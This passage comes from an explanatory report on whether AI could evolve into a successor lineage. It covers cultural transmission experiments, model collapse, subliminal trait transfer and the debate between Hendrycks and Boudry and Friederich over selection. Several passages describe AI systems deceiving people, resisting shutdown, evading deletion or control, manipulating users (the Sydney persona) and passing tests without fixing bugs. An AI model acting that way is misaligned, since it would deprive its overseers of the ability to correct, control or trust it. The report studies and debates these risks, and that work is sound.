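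Most of these changes joined separate lineages. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers whether one lineage could instead produce a new component and then make it part of the system that links parents and offspring. AI would be such a component, since humans made it.

Rainey's first route involves AI systems that do not reproduce. He calls their defining property "persistence without descent", meaning that a system lasts and keeps changing without having offspring. User feedback and repeated retraining let it keep the improvements it acquires. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on changes acquired during their lives. He thinks current language models broadly fit the description.

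These systems could still change human evolution by altering the conditions in which people live and have children, but people would remain the part that reproduces and evolves. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions allowed people to have children only if they were paired with a particular AI system. Even then, the pair would not reproduce as a unit.

In the second route, AI systems produce offspring that vary and inherit traits, so they form lineages of their own. They might then enter partnerships with humans, as separate organisms do in symbiosis. The partners' interests could diverge, and each might need ways to punish or avoid a partner that cheated. Rainey admits it would be hard to say what counts as reproduction in something that people also design.

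The third route makes AI part of how a child develops. Rainey had already proposed a simple mechanism in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023), in which the algorithms on parents' AI devices pass to devices assigned to their children. Suppose one family's AI gives better medical advice than another's, so the family's children survive more often, and they inherit that AI. Selection would then act on the combination of family and AI. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for the kind of new individual he has in mind. It would require only a reliable rule of transmission, with no change to human DNA.

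He also gives the example of businesses, which vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were all in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit and train new staff. Competition could then favour the companies whose copies most reliably resembled them. This seems easier to imagine than families with hereditary AI, because companies already open branches and have reasons to automate their routines.

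Transmissible cancers show that something produced inside one lineage can become a separate lineage. A tumour normally dies with the animal in which it arose. But a few, including a venereal tumour in dogs and a facial tumour in Tasmanian devils, spread from one animal to another and have outlived their original hosts. These tumours accumulate mutations and evolve by natural selection.

The comparison supports Rainey's claim that a new lineage can begin as part of an old one, but it makes the step look easier than it would be for AI. A cancer cell inherits all the machinery it needs to divide and only has to escape the body's controls, whereas an AI system would have to acquire factories, power and a means of repair. The tumours also still depend on their hosts, so the dog tumour would die out if dogs did.

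Rainey warns that if selection acted on humans and AI as a unit, humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. He bases this on the origin of complex cells, in which two microbes joined. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. He argues that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the lineage that starts such a partnership, so having created AI would not protect humans.

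Blackmore has used the same comparison since 2010, mainly to suggest that people might end up supplying energy to a larger machine. Rainey adds a reason to expect one partner to lose control, arguing that control goes to whichever part is best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. AI that stood to humans as the nucleus stands to mitochondria might take over the leading role, but it would still need humans and so would fail the test of continuing without human upkeep.

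In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg treat lasting AI systems as a scaffold that makes selection on human–AI combinations more likely. Hochberg also co-wrote *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which describes human–AI hybrids as "tightly-coupled but still distinctive agencies". In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026), the linguist Edward Ruoyang Shi points out that a combination could evolve as a unit without thinking as one. Selection could favour a company and its AI together even if nothing in either understood the whole.

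### One model in four versions

Whether a language model reproduces depends on what its users and the company running it do with it. The table applies Lewontin's conditions to four cases.

| Case | Inheritance | Variation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company copies the weights to a second server | Every number in the file | None, until someone adjusts a copy | None between identical copies; later, whichever version runs on more servers |
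| The company trains a new model on the old one's outputs | Habits that show in the outputs | The new model's design, its random starting weights and the choice of outputs | The outputs that engineers keep and the models they release |
| Users pass on a persona through posted text | A description of the character or samples of its speech | The wording, and how each model interprets it | The texts that people or programs repost |
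| The company retrains a single system every year | The system's own earlier state, with no offspring | Changes from year to year in one individual | At most, a choice among possible updates |

Copying a model's weights preserves its traits almost perfectly, but evolution can't begin while all the copies are identical. If a fire destroys one of two servers running identical copies, the surviving model is the same as the lost one. Selection can start once the copies differ. Suppose engineers make one version more polite and customers prefer it. If that version starts on 10 servers and doubles every month while the original stays on 10, after five months it will be on 320 of 330 servers, or 97 per cent. The conditions for evolution by selection are then met, although people are doing the choosing.

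Heredity is harder to establish when a new model learns from an old one's outputs. Suppose the new model gives the same answers as the old one to 80 out of 100 questions. A comparison model that never saw those outputs might match the old one on 70, because it learned from similar human writing. Only the ten additional matches would then be evidence of inheritance. If engineers trained the new model on a mix of outputs from twenty models, it would have no clear parent. Repeated mixing could also blend away the differences between models that selection acts on.

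A persona is a character that a chatbot adopts, with its own name, opinions and way of speaking. If someone posts a sample of it and another chatbot adopts it, the persona has reproduced somewhat like a virus, with the second model as its host. The host supplies most of what the persona needs, including grammar and general knowledge. This case is closest to Dawkins's original memes, and Sperber's objection fits it best. Lewontin's conditions could still hold if some versions of the text spread more than others and kept their differences. The persona would then evolve while the models' weights stayed the same, unless the posts ended up in later training data.

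The system that the company retrains every year does not meet the conditions, because it is one individual without offspring. It may still change more in ten years than a biological species does in a million. If the company trains ten candidates each year and keeps the best, there is briefly a small population under selection. If the company trains each version from random weights, the result is arguably a series of different systems under one name. Rainey's idea of persistence without descent best describes the case where each round of training starts from the system's existing state.

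### Succession without offspring

A single system could pass all three tests of a successor without having offspring, though Moravec expected machines to reproduce. To last, the system would have to replace its parts as they wore out, but it could make new chips and power stations for itself without making another system. In the same way, a person's skin cells divide and replace one another for decades while the person remains one individual.

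A machine successor could protect itself against accidents by keeping copies. Suppose it ran at two sites, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and either could rebuild the other before the next year began. Both sites would be lost in the same year only about once in 10,000 years. This copying is a form of repair, and as long as the sites kept the same state, it would not create a population on which selection could act.

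A single system lacks the protection that selection gives a lineage. Suppose that one update in ten contained a fault that made a system neglect its power supply. A population of a thousand would lose about a hundred members, and the rest would continue. A single system that installed updates without testing them would have less than an even chance of surviving seven. It would need to test each update first and have some standard for rejecting the bad ones.

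Some sorting can happen without reproduction. If ten companies each ran one system and nine broke down, the remaining one would probably be unusually durable. But it would have no offspring to inherit that durability and improve on it, so the process would stop there. Blackmore's replicators could keep spreading without any wish to do so, because other copies would remain when some were lost. A lone successor would have no other copies, so it would last only if its own goals or design made it keep itself in repair.

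## Evidence on whether machines can carry a culture on without people

To carry a culture on, machines would have to pass knowledge to their successors without steadily losing it, and improve it as conditions changed. They would also have to do this without people to supply new information, choose what is worth keeping and maintain the equipment. A machine could keep itself in perfect repair and still lose most of what it had learned from people. Researchers have studied the transfer and improvement of knowledge in controlled experiments, but most of the evidence on whether machines could manage without people comes from how AI companies and their users work.

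Human populations can also lose parts of their culture, even when the people survive. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes such a loss in Tasmania, which stayed inhabited after rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn canoes. The Tasmanians' own toolkit had once been larger. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago.

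### How many learners a culture needs

Henrich explains the loss with a model in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. In each generation, average skill changes by:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Δz̄ is the change in average skill, and α is how far a learner typically falls short of the person they copy. β measures how much the learners' results vary, and N is the number of learners who share information. The natural logarithm of N appears because the best result in a large group tends to be better than the best in a small one. The constant 0.577 comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve Henrich uses to describe the results.

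If α is five times β for some skill, average skill holds steady when 0.577 + ln N equals 5, which takes about 83 learners. For a harder skill, with α eight times β, it takes about 1,670. Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania is 800 learners. With that many, the easier skill would improve by about 2.3β per generation and the harder one would decline by about 0.7β. This fits the archaeological record, in which Tasmanian stone tools became finer while bone tools disappeared.

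A computer can copy a file exactly, which reduces α to zero. But if every copy is exact, β is also zero, so average skill stays the same however large N is.

The model is controversial as an account of human prehistory. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that it depends on everyone learning from the single most skilled person. If learners copy only their parents, or whatever most people do, the link between population size and skill disappears. They also point out that a shrinking population could practise more, and that people might keep using their nets even if their catch fell from 100 fish a day to 90.

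Henrich had already considered learning from parents. He multiplied the right-hand side of his equation by p, the fraction of the time that learners copy the most skilled person instead of a parent. If p is 0.1, skill changes a tenth as fast but in the same direction. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, adds that people in small societies typically learn from their parents first and then switch to someone more successful, as young Aka foragers do when they learn from great hunters. It also cites laboratory experiments in which the size of a group affected how much skill it accumulated.

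Evidence from real societies is less favourable. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review in which more than two-thirds of tests did not support the effect of population size. Henrich and colleagues reply that such tests count everyone in a census, when they should count the people who share information. Whoever is right about Tasmania, a population of machines would need a way to recognise good results, because the equation gives no improvement when p is zero.

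### Agents that build on their predecessors' work

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether machines could improve on what earlier machines had learned. The study used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In one task, the program had to discover a sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In another, it had to visit goals in the right order on a grid of 49 squares while seeing only nine at a time. In the last, it had to find a short route through a set of cities without seeing where all of them were.

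Cook and colleagues let each new agent watch the best agent of the previous generation. The chance of seeing this predecessor fell steadily to zero, so the new agent eventually had to act alone. Imitation earned no reward, and each agent could copy as much or as little as improved its score.

On all three tasks, agents that learned over several generations did better than agents that had the same total experience in one lifetime. In one version of the digit task, every generation started training from random weights, but after one round of learning from predecessors, the agents outperformed a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations. Cook and colleagues think the single agent settled too early on what it had learned first, while newcomers could start afresh and still benefit from what their predecessors knew.

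Another result supports Henrich's point that variation matters. In some experiments, the agents first learned how to learn by watching an artificial teacher that could see the answers. When this teacher was too accurate, agents on the digit task later accumulated less, apparently because they relied on watching and explored too little. When the teacher was too erratic, they did not learn to make use of others at all.

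These agents met the condition of improving over generations, but only on small tasks with a clear score. The researchers wrote the rewards, and a rule outside the agents picked the best performer for the next generation to watch. In Henrich's terms, people had made sure that p was greater than zero. An engineer can do the same for computer code by writing tests, but a test for a good theory of history is much harder to write.

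Languages are an interesting case because many different ones would work equally well. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), two language models used an invented language to communicate about the shape, colour and number of objects, and gradually made it more regular. In one example, every word for three objects ends in "pitite" and every word for two ends in "pepi". The experiment then added generations of learners that saw only some of the words. A learner that has never seen the word for three green objects can still work out how it ends, so regularity helps a language survive even when learners see only part of it.

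### What happens when models retell or relearn

Most human culture has no score, and without one a culture may drift. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) studied this with chains of language models. The first model in a chain received a human-written text, such as a scientific abstract, and passed its own version to the next model, and so on for 50 steps. The models in each chain were told to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. There were five chains for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, or 1,800 chains in total.

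Perez and colleagues measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They wanted to know whether texts that began differently would converge on the same "attractor", a state to which repeated retelling leads. For each property, they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the value towards I ÷ (1 − s), and the pull is stronger the closer s is to zero. Suppose I is 400 characters and s is 0.2. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 600 after one chain and 520 after a second, approaching 500. A text of 100 characters would grow towards the same length.

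Every combination had an attractor in this sense, but even a value of s just below 1 counts, and that would leave most texts nearly unchanged. The differences in strength are more informative. Toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing, while the instruction to rephrase largely preserved how positive a text was. Attraction was strongest when models had the most freedom, as when they continued a text. The direction of change also varied by model, as GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them.

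The text after one retelling was often a poor guide to the text after fifty. When the instruction was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B at first produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. A machine culture could therefore develop in ways that no test of a single exchange would have predicted.

The experiment does not show how much knowledge the chains lost, because a physics abstract can keep its length and tone while its main result changes. The models were also small by 2026 standards. Unlike machines with access to an archive, they could not consult the original or reject a bad version.

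Errors are harder to undo when they enter a model's weights. Shumailov and colleagues, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text its predecessor had written. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Perez and colleagues summarise this research as showing that such chains sometimes collapse towards their most likely outputs and lose the rare ones.

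Rare knowledge can be lost because each generation of models learns from only a sample of the previous one's texts. If one text in 100 mentions a fact and the next model learns from 100 texts, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions it. Later generations then cannot learn it from their predecessors. Much specialised knowledge is this rare, including knowledge that a civilisation might need only once in a century.

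Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers usually keep their old data. In their experiments, models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when it was added to a collection that still included the original human data. They explained the difference with a simple statistical model. Every generation adds the same amount of error when data is replaced, so the error after 100 generations is 100 times as large as after one. When data accumulates, the second generation adds only a quarter as much error as the first, the third adds a ninth, and the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's error.

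A machine culture could keep an archive without living people. It would depend on what humans had already written, as any heir to human culture would, but it would not need humans to write more. An old archive can't describe a new disease or a change in the climate, though. To learn about those, the machines would have to make their own observations and sort the accurate ones from the rest.

Models can also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained another copy of the same original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, this second model chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before the training. Traits generally did not transfer between models with different origins.

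The numbers seem to have carried slight statistical traces that push a closely related network toward the same preference for owls. Other kinds of model could not pick up the preference from them. This is strong evidence of heredity, because general knowledge of human writing can't explain why the preference appeared only after training on those numbers. People who inspect the training data may therefore not see what a model will inherit. However, a preference for owls is not a skill, and the experiment doesn't show that complex knowledge can be passed on in the same way.

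### When people keep what machines discover

In 2023 Levin Brinkmann and colleagues introduced the term "machine culture" for culture that machines generate or pass on. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI now creates, transmits and selects cultural material. Image generators can produce hundreds of designs for an avocado-shaped chair in seconds, assistants pass on knowledge, and recommendation systems influence which items people see. Human preferences still shape much of this, and Han and colleagues suggest studying how AI is trained on human feedback as a form of cultural selection.

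Machines have already added to human culture in the board game Go. The program AlphaGo learned by playing millions of games against itself, and human players have improved since it beat the champion Lee Sedol. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) investigated when machine discoveries would outlast the machines that made them.

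The 1,155 participants each chose ten moves through a network, and each move gained or lost points. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 each, for a total of up to 2,650. Players who always took the largest immediate gain could get at most 2,000. People dislike losses and rarely found the better strategy, but a small learning program found it after about five minutes of training.

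Brinkmann and colleagues arranged the participants in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Later participants saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and replayed that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

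In the all-human populations, only one of 600 participants discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people still used it in the final generation, after four rounds of transmission, but in the other six it had died out by then. Nine out of ten people in the first generation of learners chose to copy a machine, and everyone in the last generation of the mixed populations could trace their learning back to a machine. About 30 to 50 per cent of participants in each later generation could explain the strategy in writing, so many understood what they had copied.

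Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery will last among humans if people would seldom find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works better. These conditions explain why some discoveries don't become part of human skill. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well, but biologists have not yet gained a new intuition from it that they could use without it.

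Succession would require the reverse, because machines would have to keep human discoveries after people had gone. The same conditions suggest that the safest knowledge would be what a machine can check for itself, such as whether a proof is valid or a bridge design will hold. A machine may have no reason, however, to prefer one style of poetry to another. Even knowledge with an obvious advantage can be lost, as the strategy was in six of the 15 mixed populations. If the populations kept losing it at the same rate, only one or two would still have it ten generations later.

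### Personas and agents in the wild

Outside the laboratory, AI systems already learn from text that other AI systems produced. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) calls AI both a mirror and an engine of culture, because the same model can reflect what people have written and add to it. Later models may then learn from those additions.

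The best-known case is "Sydney", a persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and alarmed users with its emotional outbursts and attempts to manipulate them. News reports and social media posts about it probably soon became training data for later models. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) reports that researchers could easily get other companies' models to behave like Sydney, and concludes that the persona spread "not by humans but by the AI training loop itself".

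That conclusion goes too far, because users provoked the outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and companies trained models on the articles. A model's ability to imitate Sydney on request is also weak evidence of inheritance, since a good model can imitate almost any character it has read about. The evidence would be stronger if otherwise identical models trained with and without the articles behaved differently when nobody had mentioned Sydney. Still, the case shows how a persona could outlast its original system, as long as people keep training models on what others have written about it.

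Users sometimes spread a persona more deliberately. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected cases in which people became attached to a chatbot persona and began promoting it. Many of them posted prompts meant to produce a similar character in other people's chatbots. The persona helped write the material, but a person usually had to post it and another had to try it out. A persona that persuades its users to post such prompts may spread faster than one that doesn't.

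On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents discussed their own consciousness and invented a religion. This looked more like a culture without people, but people had set up the agents and could tell them what to post. The security company Wiz reported that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. These figures don't show what share of the posts the owners dictated.

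In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of agents' posts on Moltbook to look for signs of human steering. An agent that runs by itself checks the site on a regular cycle, whereas instructions from its owner make the gaps between its posts irregular. Li found no viral episode that had clearly begun with an autonomous agent. Even regular timing can't prove independence, because an owner may have described the agent's personality and interests in advance.

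Even if nobody had prompted the agents, their similar posts could have come from human stories about machines becoming conscious. A better sign of culture would be a useful technique that began with one agent, spread to others that could not have worked it out from their training, and improved along the way.

### What people still supply

The strongest evidence of growing independence comes from AI companies' own work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

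These are large changes in a short time, but both figures come from the company, which used its own models for the ratings behind the second. People also supervised the work that Claude led. Even a very high share of the code would not make the process independent while people still had to approve the changes.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI acknowledges that "people still set our research priorities". The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In Henrich's terms, machines now produce much of the variation, but people still do a good deal of the selecting.

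Those figures also concern software, whereas Moravec's condition was that machines should be able to maintain and reproduce themselves physically. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, much of the electricity grid would fail within days for lack of operators and fuel deliveries. Emergency generators at data centres often have fuel for only a day or two. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could last longer, perhaps for years if little went wrong. But parts such as cooling pumps would eventually need replacing, and at present this is usually done by technicians, using spares from factories that also employ people.

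Chips would be much harder to replace than pumps. Henrich describes how the people of Tierra del Fuego made a bone-tipped arrow in 14 steps with seven tools, and notes that small errors had enormous effects on how well it worked. An advanced computer chip takes roughly a thousand steps. If each step succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time and any failure ruined the chip, only about 37 per cent of the chips would work. Chip factories also need very pure chemicals and specialised machines, which come from other companies with their own suppliers and skilled staff.

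Some of the skill involved is practical and may never have appeared in the text AI systems learn from. An engineer may know from experience that a certain vibration means a bearing is about to fail. Machines might acquire such knowledge by running the factories themselves, at first with people there to correct them. Otherwise they would have to rely on existing hardware. If one chip in 20 failed each year and nobody made any more, half would have failed within 14 years, even if the machines had kept a perfect copy of the instructions for making them.

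## Survival produced by selection

A machine that knew how to make chips would make them only if something in its goals or design led it to. Natural selection could produce that tendency without anyone planning it, because selection can fill a population with things that last even when none of them has survival as a goal.

### Ten generations of a program

A hypothetical program spreads across a company's network. In each generation, every copy starts two new copies and then shuts down, and clean-up software deletes new copies that look idle. It deletes half of the ordinary ones, so their number stays the same. Because of a coding error, ten of the first thousand copies write a line to a log file every few minutes. The clean-up software treats this as a sign of work and deletes only a fifth of their offspring, so their number grows by 60 per cent per generation.

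| Generation | Ordinary copies | Logging copies | Share that log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 990 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 990 | 105 | 10% |
| 10 | 990 | 1,100 | 53% |

After twenty generations, more than 99 per cent of the copies would write to the log. Logging would spread because copies that did it left more offspring, which inherited the behaviour. No designer intended it to protect the program, and the copies have no representation of deletion. If logging were not inherited and each new copy had a 1 per cent chance of doing it, the share would stay below 2 per cent.

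Later mistakes could build on the first. If one logging copy also began to save itself in a second folder, its descendants would do both and survive better. After enough steps, the program might seem determined to stay on the network, even though no copy was trying to stay there.

Selection can also produce creatures that want to live, as it has among animals. The same could happen among machines that can foresee their own deletion, if those that tried to prevent it left more copies.

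### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He supports the first premise with Lewontin's three conditions. He expects agents to vary because armies, companies and private users want different things. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one might tell its agent not to get caught. For heredity, he requires only that each version resemble the one before. He thinks even models trained from scratch meet this condition, because engineers reuse successful designs and data. The third condition holds because people adopt some agents more than others.

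Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is an individual's trait, w is its number of surviving offspring, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is the effect of selection, which is large when individuals with higher z have more surviving offspring. The second is the effect of differences between parents and their offspring. In the program on the network, copies that log have z = 1 and w = 1.6, and the rest have z = 0 and w = 1. The first term comes to 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.6 ÷ 1.006, or about 0.006, and the second is zero because the copies are exact. The share of logging copies therefore rises from 1 to 1.6 per cent, as in the table.

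As Hendrycks observes, the equation has no terms specific to biology. It also has no term for what causes the differences in w, so it applies equally to a drought that kills finches and a manager who cancels a product.

Hendrycks expects competition to make selection a dominant force, which meeting the conditions alone would not do. In his scenario, people check an AI's work carefully at first, then drop the checks to save money after months or years without a mistake. They give it vaguer instructions, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose to less cautious competitors. Eventually AIs run the development of new AIs, and the original designers' intentions matter less and less. He thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, although worldwide coordination could prevent the competition that drives the process.

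For the second premise, Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, even without bad intent. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. These killings cause about a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would not last long. Hendrycks likewise expects the most successful AI agents to deceive people, seek power and make themselves hard to switch off, for example by becoming essential to power grids. He doubts that kinship and the exchange of favours, which support altruism among animals, would protect people from much more capable machines. In his lecture slides, *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) calls some misalignment "inevitable given natural selection", meaning that some AIs will pursue things their makers don't want.

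"Selfish" has a very broad meaning in this argument. Hendrycks applies it to many cases where an AI automates a task and leaves someone jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, applies it to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. By this standard, electronic calculators were selfish when they replaced clerks, yet a calculator does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off. Selection for selfishness in this sense could therefore make machines widespread that have no tendency to keep themselves going.

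Hendrycks explains self-preservation in particular by saying that agents can achieve their goals only while they continue to function. This is the argument from instrumental convergence, and it would apply even to a single machine with no ancestors or rivals. Selection might then make self-preserving agents more common, but it would not be the original source of their behaviour.

### Selection by people

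Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" between his premises. The first premise requires only Lewontin's conditions, which can hold no matter who or what does the selecting. The second is plausible only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They say Hendrycks sets this difference aside on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology, but they reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

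Dogs are their main example. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds have become meek and obedient. Lewontin's conditions all hold, but the result is close to the opposite of selfishness. Selection on the network program could change direction just as easily. If an administrator noticed the trick after ten generations and swapped the two deletion rates, the share of logging copies would return to 1 per cent after another ten.

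Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. This report calls that control breeder selection. They consider today's AI domesticated because developers decide which systems to build and release. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, since people bred some dogs to fight and an army could do the same with AI weapons. The boundary between domesticated and wild is also not sharp. For example, most house cats live with people but choose their own mates.

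Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not take the choice out of human hands. Their example is air travel, which has become much safer despite fierce competition between airlines, because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI would be harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has so many uses and engineers understand its workings less well.

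The comparison works best for harms that customers notice and dislike. Customers notice a plane crash, but they might welcome an assistant that remembers everything about them, even though this makes it painful to replace. Breeder selection can therefore favour persistence when the trait that causes it is also something people want, although such an assistant would last only as long as it had customers.

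An AI might also pretend to be docile because it understands the criteria by which people select AIs. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would have a reason to pretend only if it were already selfish, so the pretense doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. If selection were the source, selfishness would have to grow over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Their reply doesn't rule out dangerous deception, but it shows that deception alone is not evidence of a drive that selection produced.

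They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably come to resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Such a contest could start by accident, or somebody could set one up on purpose. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined a walled "Robotic Park" in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to make their offspring.

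Even systems outside human control might not undergo blind selection. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent AIs would probably plan their successors. An AI that did this would choose its successors' traits itself, so the traits that lasted would depend on the goals it already had.

### Breeder and ecosystem selection

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The researchers warn that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. They therefore think evolving AI could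 become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence.

AI could also adapt faster than living things. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which announced the paper, says that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design instead of waiting for random mutations. If one copy in a million had a particular useful mutation, a population of a thousand would wait about a thousand generations for it. In an article in Stuff, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks describes the alternative, in which a language model predicts what it needs to survive, then finds the code and adds it. Every later copy could inherit the addition.

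This would spread a survival drive quickly, but it doesn't fully explain how one would begin. A model that looks for code to help it survive either already aims to survive or is following someone's instructions. A model might instead pick up such code by accident while working on something else, and selection could then preserve the code.

The paper also argues that animal breeding is a poor guide to breeding AI. Selecting cows for milk or dogs for fur colour leaves the gap in intelligence between breeder and animal unchanged. But developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which closes "the very gap that enables human control" (quoted in Boudry, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*). Each round of breeding could therefore make the next round harder to control.

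Boudry replies that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and that these now far surpass any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He argues that a desire to survive or dominate must come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess computer only chooses moves on a board, whereas an AI agent that writes software and finds security holes has the abilities it would need to get around its controls. Boudry's example is good evidence that a system can become more capable without gaining a motive to escape, but the paper's point is that people would be less able to stop a system that had one. Selecting for intelligence could thus make ecosystem selection possible without itself creating a wish to survive.

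### Who sets the criteria in Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a computer system in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Copying errors supplied variation. Ray gave the programs no task and did not choose the winners, so a program's success depended only on how many copies it left. Some programs evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' copying instructions instead of carrying their own, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites.

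Tierra is therefore a case of ecosystem selection, although Ray wrote the rules of its world. Such rules can strongly affect what evolves. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a study in which researchers varied the senses of simulated agents and the size of their world to find out when particular behaviours evolved. Tierra's programs, like computer viruses, still depended on human upkeep.

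The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. It picks an agent from the archive, has a language model produce a changed version, and tests the result. The changes can also improve the agents' ability to modify themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the system as a sign that AI development is "edging closer" to an ecosystem.

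Boudry disagrees because people set the tests. An agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its scores on SWE-bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. Boudry is right that this is breeder selection, even though much of the variation is automatic. An agent that resisted deletion would gain nothing unless its resistance also raised its score. Tests can still favour behaviour their designers did not intend, such as passing a test without fixing the bug, but the designers can replace a faulty test.

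Most real uses of AI will be harder to classify. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable limits before they can act on the distinction. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not just the model's abilities. One useful measure might be the share of new copies that start without a person's approval. That share would be zero for a model that only its developer can copy, and close to 100 per cent in Tierra.

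### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered him on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and he continued the argument on his blog.

One dispute was about whether people still act as breeders when there are many of them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and alter it. The April paper argued that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that medieval farmers were still breeding their crops when they improved them through countless separate and often unconscious choices. He adds that breeders with different tastes would pull AI in many directions, making it less likely that one selfish type would take over. Müller and colleagues did not respond to this in July.

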